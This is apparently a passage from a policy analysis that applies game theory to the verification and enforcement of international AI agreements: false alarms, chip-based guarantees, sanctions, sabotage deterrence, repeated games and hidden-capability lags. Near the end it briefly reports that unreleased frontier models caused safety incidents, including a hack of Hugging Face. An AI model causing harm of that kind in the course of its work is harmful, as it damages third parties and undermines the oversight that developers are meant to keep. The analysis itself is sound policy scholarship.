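False alarms can do serious harm to the agreement's chances of surviving. If each review has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a complying state has about a 40% chance of setting one off within ten reviews. If two complying states are inspected, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 64%. Avenhaus and Okada show that, in a long sequence of reviews with suitable discounting, an inspector can judge a procedure by its average time to an alarm under compliance and under violation.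 In this example, the averages are 20 reviews for a complier and fewer than two for a violator. That ratio is good for a factory audit, but an average of 20 reviews before a false alarm may be too short for an agreement whose collapse starts an AI race.

State A would also regret following the rule. After one alarm, it is 57% sure that B is cheating. If it waits, its expected payoff is 0.57 × 0.6 + 0.43 × 2.5, or about 1.4, compared with 1.0 from racing. It should resume its programme only if it is more than 79% sure. If B expects A to ignore a single alarm, the alarm no longer deters B from cheating.

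Requiring a second, independent alarm helps with all of these problems. The false-alarm rate falls to one in 400, and a double alarm is right 94% of the time. The chance of catching a violator also falls, to 36%, but this is still slightly above the roughly 32% needed for deterrence. Waiting for confirmation delays A's response, however. The two tests also have to be independent, and two satellites photographing the same misleading building would tend to produce the same error.

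How much an alarm proves also depends on what the observer believed beforehand.

| Prior chance of cheating | After one alarm | After two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 59% |
| 10% | 57% | 94% |
| 30% | 84% | 98% |

O'Neill's *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (1991) points out that two officials can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence and both be reasoning correctly. He was writing about Reagan administration officials, who had called for verification that would leave as little ambiguity as possible about Soviet compliance, and his model shows why that can be the wrong goal.

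In his example, the inspecting side replaces a poor test with a much better one. The other side knows this and cheats less, so an alarm becomes harder to believe.

| | Poor test | Better test |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm if the other side is cheating | 30% | 76% |
| Alarm if it is complying | 20% | 10% |
| How often it cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Chance that an alarm is right | 63% | 50% |
| Chance of cheating if there is no alarm | 50% | 3% |
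| Inspecting side's expected payoff | 0.73 | 0.89 |

An alarm from the better test leaves the observer completely undecided about whether a violation occurred, but the observer is still better off overall. If deterrence is perfect, every alarm is false, and automatic retaliation punishes only the innocent. Automatic retaliation may still be worth having because it prevents violations, but it is a poor response to a single ambiguous signal. A rule under which the first alarm triggers a more intrusive inspection, and a refusal or second alarm triggers retaliation, keeps most of the deterrence with far less harm from false alarms.

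O'Neill also objects to describing a verification system by its detection rate alone. An inspector who reports a violation every time has a perfect detection rate. Any proposal for AI verification that gives a figure for q should also give the false-alarm rate that goes with it.

### Comparing agreements built on chips

Hardware might help inspectors. In *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider fitting AI chips with a secure processor that can prove what the chip has been used for or block forbidden uses. Their report includes a small model for judging whether an agreement based on such chips would last.

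The payoff when both sides comply is 1. Winning an AI race is worth more than 1, while losing it and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. As soon as one side discovers a violation, it abandons the agreement too and the two race. Cheating on a complier doesn't pay as long as

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × first defector's chance of winning < 1.

Detection affects the model only through the last factor, the chance that the side that defects first wins. If the other side notices at once, the race is nearly even and that chance is close to 50%. The longer the violation stays hidden, the higher the chance rises. In Aarne and Petrie's main example, winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, so the agreement is stable if the first defector's chance of winning is below 74%.

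To compare this with the earlier threshold, suppose that a violator wins 50% of the time if the other side catches it in time and 95% of the time otherwise. The limit on the violator's overall chance of winning then implies a minimum probability of timely detection.

| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe | First defector's chance of winning must be below | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
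| 1.5 | 10% | 74% | 47% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% | 55% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% | 88% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% | 45% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% | Impossible |

In the last row, even an evenly matched race is worth more than the agreement, so the game is a deadlock and there is no agreement for inspection to protect. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the result is very sensitive to the value of winning, which they set at 1.5 as a compromise. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might put it between 2 and 10, while one that mainly wanted to keep what it had might put it near 1.

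Stability again depends on the states trusting each other, and Aarne and Petrie describe the stable case as a stag hunt. With their main parameter values and a 70% chance that the first defector wins, a state needs to be about 83% confident that its rival will comply before it prefers to comply itself.

The model is most useful for comparing two agreement designs. In a verification-only agreement, chips report how they are used but don't restrict that use. Violations are detected quickly, so the first defector gets only a small lead. But both sides hold large stocks of unrestricted computing power, and the race that follows could be sudden and very dangerous. Aarne and Petrie note that this danger may discourage cheating.

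In a ruleset agreement, the chips block forbidden work. This is usually safer, but it becomes a problem if one state finds a flaw that unlocks its own chips while its rival's stay locked. Suppose the flaw raises the first defector's chance of winning to 85%. With winning worth 1.5 and a 10% risk of catastrophe, defecting is then worth 1.15, and the agreement is unstable for the state that knows about the flaw. A software flaw would be worse than one that required workers to tamper with each chip by hand, because the state could exploit it on all its chips at once. A ruleset agreement therefore gives states fewer opportunities to cheat but a larger gain if they find one. The stability condition measures only that gain, so a full comparison would also need the chance of finding a flaw.

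The report states that cooperation is stable, whatever the first defector's chance of winning, if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 divided by the value of winning. The cutoff should be 1 minus that fraction, which follows from the inequality. If winning is worth 4, the correct cutoff is 75%, not the printed 25%. At a 30% risk of catastrophe, a defector with a 90% chance of winning would expect a payoff of 2.5, compared with 1 for complying, so the agreement would be unstable even though the risk is above the printed cutoff.

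Aarne and Petrie treat defeat and catastrophe as equally bad, but they say this is unrealistic because a state would probably rather lose to other humans than be destroyed by AI. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% limit in their main example would fall to about 68%.

They also admit that the model has an impossible implication, which is that at a high enough risk of catastrophe, no state would defect even if it were sure to win. With winning worth 1.5 and a 40% risk, a certain winner expects only 0.9. But a state that far ahead could slow down and use part of its lead to work on safety. If that halved the risk to 20% and lowered its chance of winning to 90%, defecting would be worth 1.08, and the agreement would no longer hold. Aarne and Petrie think this matters little for the agreements that interest them most. They are probably right about agreements with fast detection, because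 a violator that is found out quickly has little lead to use, but the problem matters a good deal when a project can stay hidden for years.

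## Choosing a response that would really be carried out

The 32% detection threshold in the running example holds only if State A would resume its own programme after finding State B's hidden project. Racing wouldn't undo the violation, and it would make the world more dangerous for both states. If B therefore expects A to hold back, inspections wouldn't deter B even if they found every undeclared data centre.

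### When the threat to restart is credible

Once State A has proof of the violation, it can restart and get R = 1.0, or keep waiting and get S = 0.6. It does better by restarting, so the threat is credible. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan breaks this comparison into its parts. A state that restarts wins back a share of control over advanced AI, which has value only if the state survives the race. In return, it pays for an active programme and exposes its survival to the extra danger of a second project. Restarting is better when

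(1 − p₂) × value of shared control > extra cost + (p₂ − p₁) × value of survival,

where p₁ is the risk of catastrophe with one project under way and p₂ is the risk with two. In the example, the left side is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8. What A has already spent on inspection doesn't count, since A can't get it back.

The margin is fairly thin. Suppose both governments come to believe that a two-sided race is more dangerous than 40%, and nothing else changes.

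| Risk if both race | R | S | Gain from the agreement (C − R) | Would A restart? | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.5 | Yes | 32% |
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.8 | Yes | 28% |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.1 | No | No level is enough |

Up to a danger of about 53%, a more dangerous race makes the agreement easier to enforce, because a caught violator loses more. Above that point R is lower than S, so the game becomes chicken and the threat fails. At 60%, B can expect 3.2 from cheating whether or not inspectors catch it. Both states also have more to gain from an agreement at 60% than at 40%, so greater fear of a race can give them more reason to make an agreement while also weakening it.

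Whether B is deterred depends on how much it thinks A fears a race. If A puts the risk from a race at 60%, B puts it at 40% and each knows the other's view, only B can deter the other side, so the more worried government is the one exposed to cheating. That government could try to bind itself, for example with a law ordering training to resume after a confirmed violation, but its legislature could repeal the law when it was needed and would have good reason to.

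The table raises only the risk of a two-sided race, but growing fear of AI would normally raise the other risks too. If all three of Gan's risks rise in proportion, the threat to race in response to cheating stops being credible once they are 40% higher than in the example, at 14% with no project, 28% with one and 56% with two. The temptation to cheat disappears only when the risks have doubled, so between those points each state would want to cheat and neither would race in response.

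Gan also tests the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. By restarting, the leader would recover control worth only 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and lose 0.6, so it would wait, and no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. Safety research during the pause makes a later race less dangerous, and the threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the first day. Governments that expect the higher risk would need some other response for the agreement's first half year, which is also when they know least about each other's intentions.

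*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that even a credible restart may be slow if the chips themselves enforce the limits, because the injured state may start unlocking its own chips only after a violation is found.

### Expulsion from the agreement's benefits

Gan's game gives the injured state only two choices. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists others, including sanctions, export controls, cyberattacks, military strikes, and withdrawing security guarantees or a share in AI's benefits.

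Withdrawing benefits has a precedent in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Its members accept limits on weapons in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology, and a violator can lose that access. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests equivalents for AI, such as revoking the licences that let chips run offline.

The 2018 payoff theory assumed that a party that cheats keeps its share of the agreement's benefits. If it is instead expelled when caught, it loses that share but can continue its own project. It gains the project's net value, v, whether or not it is caught, and it is caught with probability q. Expulsion therefore deters cheating if q is at least v divided by the value of the share.

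| Example from the 2018 theory | v | Value of the share | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 0.5 | 4.5 | 11% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, State A | 4.4 | 4.0 | 110% (impossible) |
| Prisoner's dilemma, State B | 5.8 | 4.0 | 145% (impossible) |
| Deadlock | 7.0 | 4.875 | 144% (impossible) |

Expulsion works easily in the chicken example but fails in the others, even if detection is certain. More generous terms wouldn't help in the deadlock example, because each state would need at least 72% of the benefits.

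One great advantage of expulsion is that the injured state may profit from it. In the chicken example, a complier whose rival cheats gets −0.9, and would get −4 by racing. If it can take over the violator's forfeited share and run the joint programme just as well alone, it gets 3.6. It would then hardly hesitate to expel the violator, and the risk of escalation is low because expulsion doesn't attack anything the violator owns.

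The punishment can also take effect quickly, at least where chips need regular licences to keep working. But a violator may have built its hidden project with unregistered chips. Expulsion also works only if the violator still wants benefits it has yet to receive, and a state whose secret project has succeeded may have little use for a share in someone else's. A complete pause produces no new AI to share, so the parties would have to add a benefit that members would not want to lose, such as access to existing models or chips.

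### Economic sanctions

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition whose enforcement starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions. Its detection methods are meant for covert violations, but detection alone can't stop a state that is willing to violate openly. A state caught violating in secret may become willing to continue in the open.

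When added to racing, sanctions that lowered a caught violator's payoff by 1.0 reduced the detection needed in the running example from 32% to 22%. If State A instead stays at its limit and relies on sanctions alone, the chance of detection times the loss they impose must be at least 0.7, which is what B gains by cheating. A loss of 1.0 therefore requires 70% detection, and a loss of 2.0 requires 35%. A loss below 0.7 can't deter B even if detection is certain.

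State A also has to be willing to impose the sanctions. Suppose they reduce A's payoff by 0.3 through lost trade. If B's project goes ahead regardless, A's payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.3. If the sanctions persuade B to stop, A's payoff returns to about 2.5, minus the 0.3. Sanctions are therefore better for A than doing nothing if they have at least a 16% chance of success, and better than restarting if the chance is at least 37%. A government that expects to sign other agreements might impose them anyway to protect its reputation, but a one-shot game leaves out that motive.

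Sanctions carry less risk of war than an attack, and they are easy to lift if an alarm proves false. Their main weakness is that they work slowly, because economic damage builds up over months or years while the hidden project keeps advancing. Restrictions on AI itself are more direct but may still delay the project only slightly. In Gan's model, a follower needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a stand-in for hardware controls, extends this to 13.3 months, and halving the rate at which it absorbs the leader's methods extends it to 14.9 months. Both results assume that the measures are in force from the start. Measures imposed after a late discovery would achieve less.

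Sharing the cost among many countries makes sanctions easier to sustain. Under the nuclear treaty, violations can go to the UN Security Council, which may order a collective response. This doesn't work when the violator is the United States or China, since each has a veto.

### Sabotage of the violator's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose deterrence by sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. If a state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals disable the project. Their responses can escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. The basic version needs no treaty, though the paper also recommends mutual inspection and talks about which activities would provoke an attack.

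Nuclear deterrence relies on threatening retaliation after an attack, when destroying the enemy's cities no longer saves one's own. Sabotage is supposed to remove the danger before it arrives, so the injured state has a much better reason to act. In the running example, suppose that sabotage stops B's project 60% of the time and that A restarts its own programme if it fails. Ignoring the cost of the operation, A's expected payoff is 0.6 × 2.5 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 1.9, compared with 1.0 from restarting at once. If war would be as bad as an AI catastrophe, A should prefer sabotage whenever the chance of war is below about 43%.

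That alarmingly high limit follows from Gan's payoffs, which give a lone complier 0.6 and a state destroyed while waiting −0.2. If surviving without control were worth 5 to each state instead of 1, B would still be tempted to cheat, but A would accept no more than about a 26% chance of war. So the credibility of sabotage depends heavily on how bad a government thinks living under a rival's superintelligence would be.

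*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes an objection by the RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues that the threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to halt its AI programme, because it loses the programme either way. The running example partly supports this objection. If A destroys the project after B has paid for it in full, and the agreement then resumes, B's payoff is 1.9. Deterring B then requires a 54% chance of detection, compared with 32% when A responds by racing. If sabotage works only 60% of the time and A waits when it fails, the required chance rises to 90%.

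Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined rival. The rival has to divert resources from research to protection. If the threat covers only the riskiest methods, the rival also has a reason to choose safer ones over methods such as "intelligence recursion", which they single out and in which AI systems carry out AI research with no human involvement. Both effects benefit safety in general, but a violator that switches to a safer method is still violating the agreement.

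**Whether the attacker can find and destroy the target.** In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for RAND, Mazarr argues that the threat of attack is not credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war. Mazarr adds that a side that reached superintelligence before the attack could prevent it.

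Hendrycks and Khoja point out that today's frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to go underground easily, that most AI companies have lax security, and that powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. This is a good answer for a large, visible project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that stability depends on each side having enough visibility as well as enough capacity for sabotage, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this visibility is harder to get than the proposal assumes. A secret violator will have chosen its site and methods to avoid being seen. Inspectors may learn from a defector that a project exists without learning where it is, which is enough for A to restart but not to sabotage the project.

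A mistaken attack also does more harm than mistaken sanctions, because a state can lift sanctions and apologise but can't undo a missile strike. In the false-alarm example of the previous section, a single alarm was right 57% of the time, so a state that attacked on that evidence would hit an innocent partner in 43% of cases.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* holds that deterrence needs a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to punish anyone who crosses it, and finds that the proposal falls short. David Abecassis has argued that recursion might produce superintelligence in only days or weeks, too fast for a response. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months to years. They add that deterrence often works without precise lines, citing American threats to answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, which have never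 specified how devastating the attack would have to be.

An agreement would settle part of this dispute, because its limits would be the red line, but small violations would remain a problem. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, describes "salami-slicing", in which a state expands its computing power and training runs so gradually that no single step seems worth a war. Under a written limit, each step over it is a violation, but a missile strike is still not a believable response to a training run 5% over the limit. Early rungs of the ladder, such as a minor cyberattack, are more believable and give the violator a chance to back down.

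Delaney, who works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, also estimates how likely the whole mechanism is to work against an American lead. China would have to expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (about 70%), its attacks would have to delay the American project by at least six months (60%), and the United States would have to back down rather than risk a world war (60%). The product is about 25%. These figures are personal judgements, and Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. The estimate is for an open race, so the chance of stopping a hidden project would probably be lower.

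Sabotage deters only if AI projects remain vulnerable to it, so Hendrycks and Khoja advise states against hardening them in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if projects did become resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, which they consider dangerously unstable. A company that protects its models from thieves may therefore also be removing rivals' options for responses milder than a missile strike.

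Mazarr instead recommends that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, continue their own development, and harden and disperse their systems. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also prefer resilience to slowing anyone's progress. This approach reduces the danger of what Mazarr and two colleagues called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" and makes being cheated less disastrous.

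But a moderate amount of resilience can undermine an agreement, even though more would make it safer, because it can remove the threat of a restart while a party still gains by cheating. In the running example, suppose resilience lets a complier keep 0.5 of the value of control that a lone violator would otherwise take. S rises from 0.6 to 1.0, the same as R, so A no longer has a reason to restart. T falls from 3.2 to 2.8, which is still above the 2.5 that B gets by complying. Cheating stops benefiting B only when the complier can keep about 0.9.

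### When states sabotage each other without waiting for a violation

Deterrence also requires a promise to leave complying states alone. That promise is not credible in the one-shot version of Root's RAND model, where mutual sabotage is the equilibrium.

Suppose a campaign of sabotage gives the state that runs it a net gain of 0.3 and its rival a loss of 1.0. Each state does better by sabotaging the other, no matter what the other does, and if both do so, each ends up 0.7 worse off. The threat of sabotage is credible here, but it can't deter a violation because a state that complies would be sabotaged anyway.

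Root's finding that repeated play makes the rivalry worse is notable, because repetition helps the players cooperate in many other games.

Accumulating risks, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of dangerous systems, can still make cooperation possible. In the invented example, sabotage would no longer be worthwhile if a hostile policy also brought more than 0.3 of shared harm on the state that chose it. The accumulated harm can pass such a threshold even if each year's risk looks tolerable. For example, a 2% annual risk of catastrophe comes to about 18% over ten years.

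Root's conclusion is consistent with the finding that fear of a race can destroy the threat holding an agreement together, because the effect of risk depends on whether it comes from a lone project or from adding a second. Danger that comes mainly from a second project discourages the injured state from responding but leaves the violator's temptation intact. If a lone project is dangerous enough, the risk discourages the violation itself. In Gan's example, cheating is no longer worthwhile once a lone project carries more than a 34% risk of catastrophe, and the agreement then no longer depends on anyone's willingness to punish.

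## Modelling repeated decisions and hidden progress

The games so far give each state a single decision. Under a real agreement, a government decides repeatedly whether to comply, and each decision can depend on what it has learned about its rival. It can therefore punish a violation by withdrawing future cooperation, and this threat can sustain an agreement even in a prisoner's dilemma.

### How repetition supports compliance

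The simplest version of the threat is a strategy called "grim trigger", in which a state complies until the other side defects and then races forever. Suppose the invented payoffs from the first table (C = 3, T = 4, R = 1) apply to each round, and δ is how much a state values a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. A δ of 0.9 can mean that the state is slightly impatient, or that the game has a 10% chance of ending before the next round.

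Complying forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). Defecting brings 4 in the current round and 1 in every later round. Complying is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R) = 1/3.

This is the same fraction as the detection threshold for a single decision, but it applies to patience instead of detection. The threat is credible because, in a prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing when its rival races.

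If the violation is secret, the other side goes on complying until it finds out. Suppose it finds out with probability q in each round. Grim trigger then deters cheating when

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − C) / [δ(C − R)].

Inspectors need only about a 6% chance per round of finding the project when the discount factor δ is 0.9, but a 50% chance when it is 0.5. Patient states can rely on weaker inspections because a violator that escapes notice this year may still lose its partner's cooperation next year.

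Under grim trigger, a single false alarm would also end cooperation for good. The states could instead race for one round and then go back to complying. This milder punishment deters cheating only if δ is at least 1/2.

The folk theorem generalises these results. If players are patient enough, almost any pattern of play that gives each of them more on average than it could guarantee for itself can be an equilibrium. In the example, such patterns include mutual compliance and an arrangement in which the two states take turns exploiting each other, for an average of 2 each. Racing forever is also an equilibrium, so although repetition makes compliance possible, the states still have to settle on it.

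A known last round destroys all of this in a prisoner's dilemma. In the last round there is no future cooperation to lose, so both states defect. Both can foresee this, so a threat to defect in the last round has no force in the round before, and they defect then as well. The same reasoning carries back to the first round. As Abraham and colleagues note in their RAND report, cooperation needs a game with no end, or one whose end the players can't predict. (A stag hunt doesn't unravel like this, because two states that trust each other are willing to comply even in the last round.)

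### When one breakthrough ends the game

The end of AI development is unpredictable, but it may leave the loser unable to punish anyone. Abraham and colleagues therefore add a second model, in which two countries choose between the baseline and accelerated pace in every round until one of them develops AGI. In each round, the probability that AGI does not arrive is p, which is unrelated to confidence in a rival. While the game continues, both countries earn interim returns from lesser advances, and these returns depend on what each chose in that round. When AGI arrives, they receive the payoffs of the one-shot model, where g is the first-mover gain and c the shared harm.

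Suppose both countries follow grim trigger. On average, p/(1 − p) rounds pass before the round in which AGI arrives, so complying throughout is worth

C + [p/(1 − p)] × both-comply return.

A country that defects may be lucky enough for AGI to arrive in that same round, which has probability 1 − p and pays C + g − c. Otherwise it earns the lone-defector return once, and then enters a race worth

C − c + [p/(1 − p)] × both-race return.

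Comparing the two plans gives the condition for compliance:

c + p(both-comply return − both-race return)/(1 − p) > (1 − p)g + p(lone-defector return − both-race return).

The left side is what a country loses when the agreement collapses, and the right side is what it gains by being the first to cheat. Let g = 1.6 and c = 1, so that the game would be a prisoner's dilemma if the countries chose only once. Let the interim returns be 1.0 if both comply, 0.8 if both race and 1.5 for a lone defector.

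| Chance of AGI in each round | p | Left side | Right side | Does compliance hold? | Longest a violation can stay hidden and still be deterred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 2.80 | 0.79 | Yes | 4 rounds |
| 20% | 0.8 | 1.80 | 0.88 | Yes | 2 rounds |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.20 | 1.15 | Barely | 1 round |
| 80% | 0.2 | 1.05 | 1.42 | No | None |

Compliance fails once the chance of AGI arriving in a given round exceeds about 53%. Restraint weakens as AGI gets closer for two reasons. First, retaliation deprives a cheater of later rounds of cooperation, and fewer of those remain. Second, the cheater's extra chance of reaching AGI first is more likely to matter before anyone can respond. If AGI is certain to arrive in the current round, the condition reduces to c > g, as in the one-shot model.

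The last column extends the model to secret violations. Abraham and colleagues assume that the other country responds in the next round. If it takes n rounds to find out, the right side of the condition becomes

(1 − pⁿ) × [g + p(lone-defector return − both-race return)/(1 − p)].

A project that stays hidden for five rounds is worth the risk even when AGI has only a 10% chance of arriving in each round. A project that is never discovered is worthwhile at every value of p, because the cheater receives the lone-defector return for as long as the game lasts.

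Several of the model's assumptions favour compliance. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is stable at high p if the both-comply return is above the both-race return, but racing might well bring both countries more revenue in the meantime. If the both-race return in the example were 1.2 instead of 0.8, compliance would fail at every value of p. The model also doesn't discount future rounds, so a catastrophe in the hundredth round counts as much as one in the next round. If each country valued each round 10% less than the one before, the agreement would still hold at p = 0.9 but not at p = 0.5.

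Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the chance of AGI is unlikely to stay fixed, since it may grow as knowledge accumulates. This could make the agreement collapse from the first round rather than weaken gradually. If both countries know that p will fall permanently from 0.9 to 0.2 in the twentieth round, they will race from then on whatever happens earlier, so the threat of a race deters neither of them in the nineteenth. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, as it does when the last round is known. Uncertainty about when the dangerous period will begin could prevent this, so a public forecast of AGI that both governments believed might do some harm by reducing that uncertainty.

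### Pacing development as safety advances

In RAND's model, countries can choose only between two speeds, and nothing they learn makes AGI safer. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* relaxes both assumptions. In its model, two firms risk a disaster whenever the leader is ahead of a safety threshold, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm can advance at any speed from 0 to 1, while the threshold advances at a constant speed s (g in the paper) between 0 and 1. A firm "paces" when it advances at the same speed as the threshold and "races" when it advances at full speed.

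A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability increases and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability increases. The hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes per unit of time, can rise as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety. Fudenberg and Koh summarise this hazard with an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give a race from the threshold the same value. Two cutoffs divide the possible cases into three regions.

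| Effective hazard | What is stable | Range if α = 2, β = 1 and s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − s)(α − β) | Only racing | Below 0.5 |
| Between the cutoffs | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − s)α | Only pacing | Above 1 |

When both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − s)(α − β). If the hazard is below this lower cutoff, both prefer the race, as in a deadlock. A leader whose rival will never slow down gives up profit growth of (1 − s)α by slowing to the safe pace, so it will do this for a while only if the hazard is above that upper cutoff. Between the two cutoffs, each firm wants to pace if the other will, as in a stag hunt.

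The prisoner's dilemma does not arise because each firm can see the other's capability at all times. If one firm speeds up, its rival responds before it has built any lead, so it never gets the temptation payoff T. Fudenberg and Koh show that, for the low and middle regions and provided the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, firms starting together at the threshold can pace forever if and only if both prefer pacing to racing. A grim trigger strategy is enough to enforce this pacing.

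Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because firms lose less by waiting. If the hazard is constant and s rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs in the example fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. A higher hazard also favours pacing. Patience helps too, but only if the hazard grows with the distance from safety, since a patient firm gives more weight to the greater dangers later in the race. With a constant hazard, the discount rate doesn't affect the cutoffs.

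Patience can also support riskier arrangements. In part of the middle region, sufficiently patient firms have an equilibrium in which they take turns running ahead of safety, and both earn more than they would by pacing. Firms in the model lose only their profits in a disaster, whereas governments would also lose citizens and territory, so they ought to be more willing to pace.

### Capabilities that stay hidden for a fixed lag

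The prisoner's dilemma returns when firms can hide their progress. In an extension of the model, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm deploys each new AI model after a fixed lag, L. Until then, the new AI model is invisible to the rival, earns no profit and creates no risk. Both firms have paced so far, and each continues to pace unless it sees something inconsistent with pacing by the other, in which case it races.

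A firm that cheats can go at full speed for a time L before its rival notices. By then the cheater is ahead by (1 − s)L. The rival starts to race at the same speed, so the cheater keeps its lead until a disaster occurs.

The effect of the lag depends on the hazard. If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, the firms can't sustain pacing at any lag. At or above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium at every lag, because even an undetected race is too dangerous to be worthwhile. Between the cutoffs, provided the hazard always stays below the upper one, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is no longer than a critical length, L*. Racing is an equilibrium at every lag.

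The critical lag is easy to calculate if the hazard, λ, is constant. With α = 2, β = 1, s = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, pacing is worth 0.4 and cheating is worth

1/a − e^(−aL) × (1/a − 1/b), where a = 1.5 + λ and b = 2 + λ.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which firms will pace |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

The time units are abstract, so a lag of 0.61 doesn't correspond to any number of months. At a hazard of 0.6, both firms prefer pacing to racing, but they can sustain it only if each learns of the other's progress almost immediately. With faster safety progress, they can sustain pacing despite longer lags. At a hazard of 0.8, raising s from 0.4 to 0.5 lengthens the critical lag from 0.15 to 0.35, and at s = 0.6 the limit disappears.

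At the critical lag of 0.61, a cheater is 0.30 units of capability ahead when its rival finds out. For the rest of the race, the cheater earns about 36% more, and the rival about 46% less, than they would if they were level.

### Unreleased models that are already useful and dangerous

The assumption that hidden models do nothing until deployment is hard to reconcile with events in 2026. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. Unreleased models also caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping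 a model internal doesn't make it safe."

How much dropping the assumption changes the critical lag depends on whether profit and risk move together. The table uses the same example with a hazard of 0.9. It assumes that complying firms create no risk and that a rival still finds out only after the lag.

| When a hidden model starts to matter | Longest lag at which firms will pace |
|---|---|
| Profit and risk both start at deployment (the paper's assumption) | 0.61 |
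| Profit and risk both start at once | 0.61 |
| Profit starts at once, risk at deployment | 0.13 |
| Risk starts at once, profit at deployment | No limit |

If profit and risk both start immediately, the cheater faces the same gains and dangers as before, only sooner, so the critical lag stays the same. If profit comes first, cheating is much more attractive. If risk comes first, the cheater endangers itself for some time before it gains anything, and in this example pacing is stable at any lag. The incidents that Mills describes are evidence of early risk, and the mathematical results are evidence of early benefits, though proving a result is not the same as earning revenue. A violator that used its hidden models for private gain while keeping them well contained would be close to the third row.

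A hidden model can also speed up research on the next one, but the paper rules this out by assuming a fixed maximum speed. AP (2026) reported an independent finding that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. If hidden models let a cheater work at one and a half times the maximum speed until its rival finds out, the critical lag in the example falls from 0.61 to about 0.12. This seems to me the most serious problem with the assumption, because the benefit grows with the capability the cheater is hiding.

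The lags are long enough to matter. Kaplan (2026) published data on Anthropic's models back to 2023 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and noted that AI companies rarely share such figures. According to a Chinese account of the data, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the charts include internal models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released by early December. The November model scored well above the company's best public one. A rival that judged Anthropic only by its releases would have been up to four months behind.

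Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that resembles pacing in the model. Companies would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well an AI model predicts text after its first stage of training. They would cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Reinforcement learning comes later and doesn't affect pretraining loss, so a company could use it to make its models more capable while staying within a loss limit.

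Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag with "embedded evaluators", outsiders such as the independent evaluator METR who track a company's internal progress. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would monitor measures such as the share of AI research that AI performs and the company's allocation of computing power.

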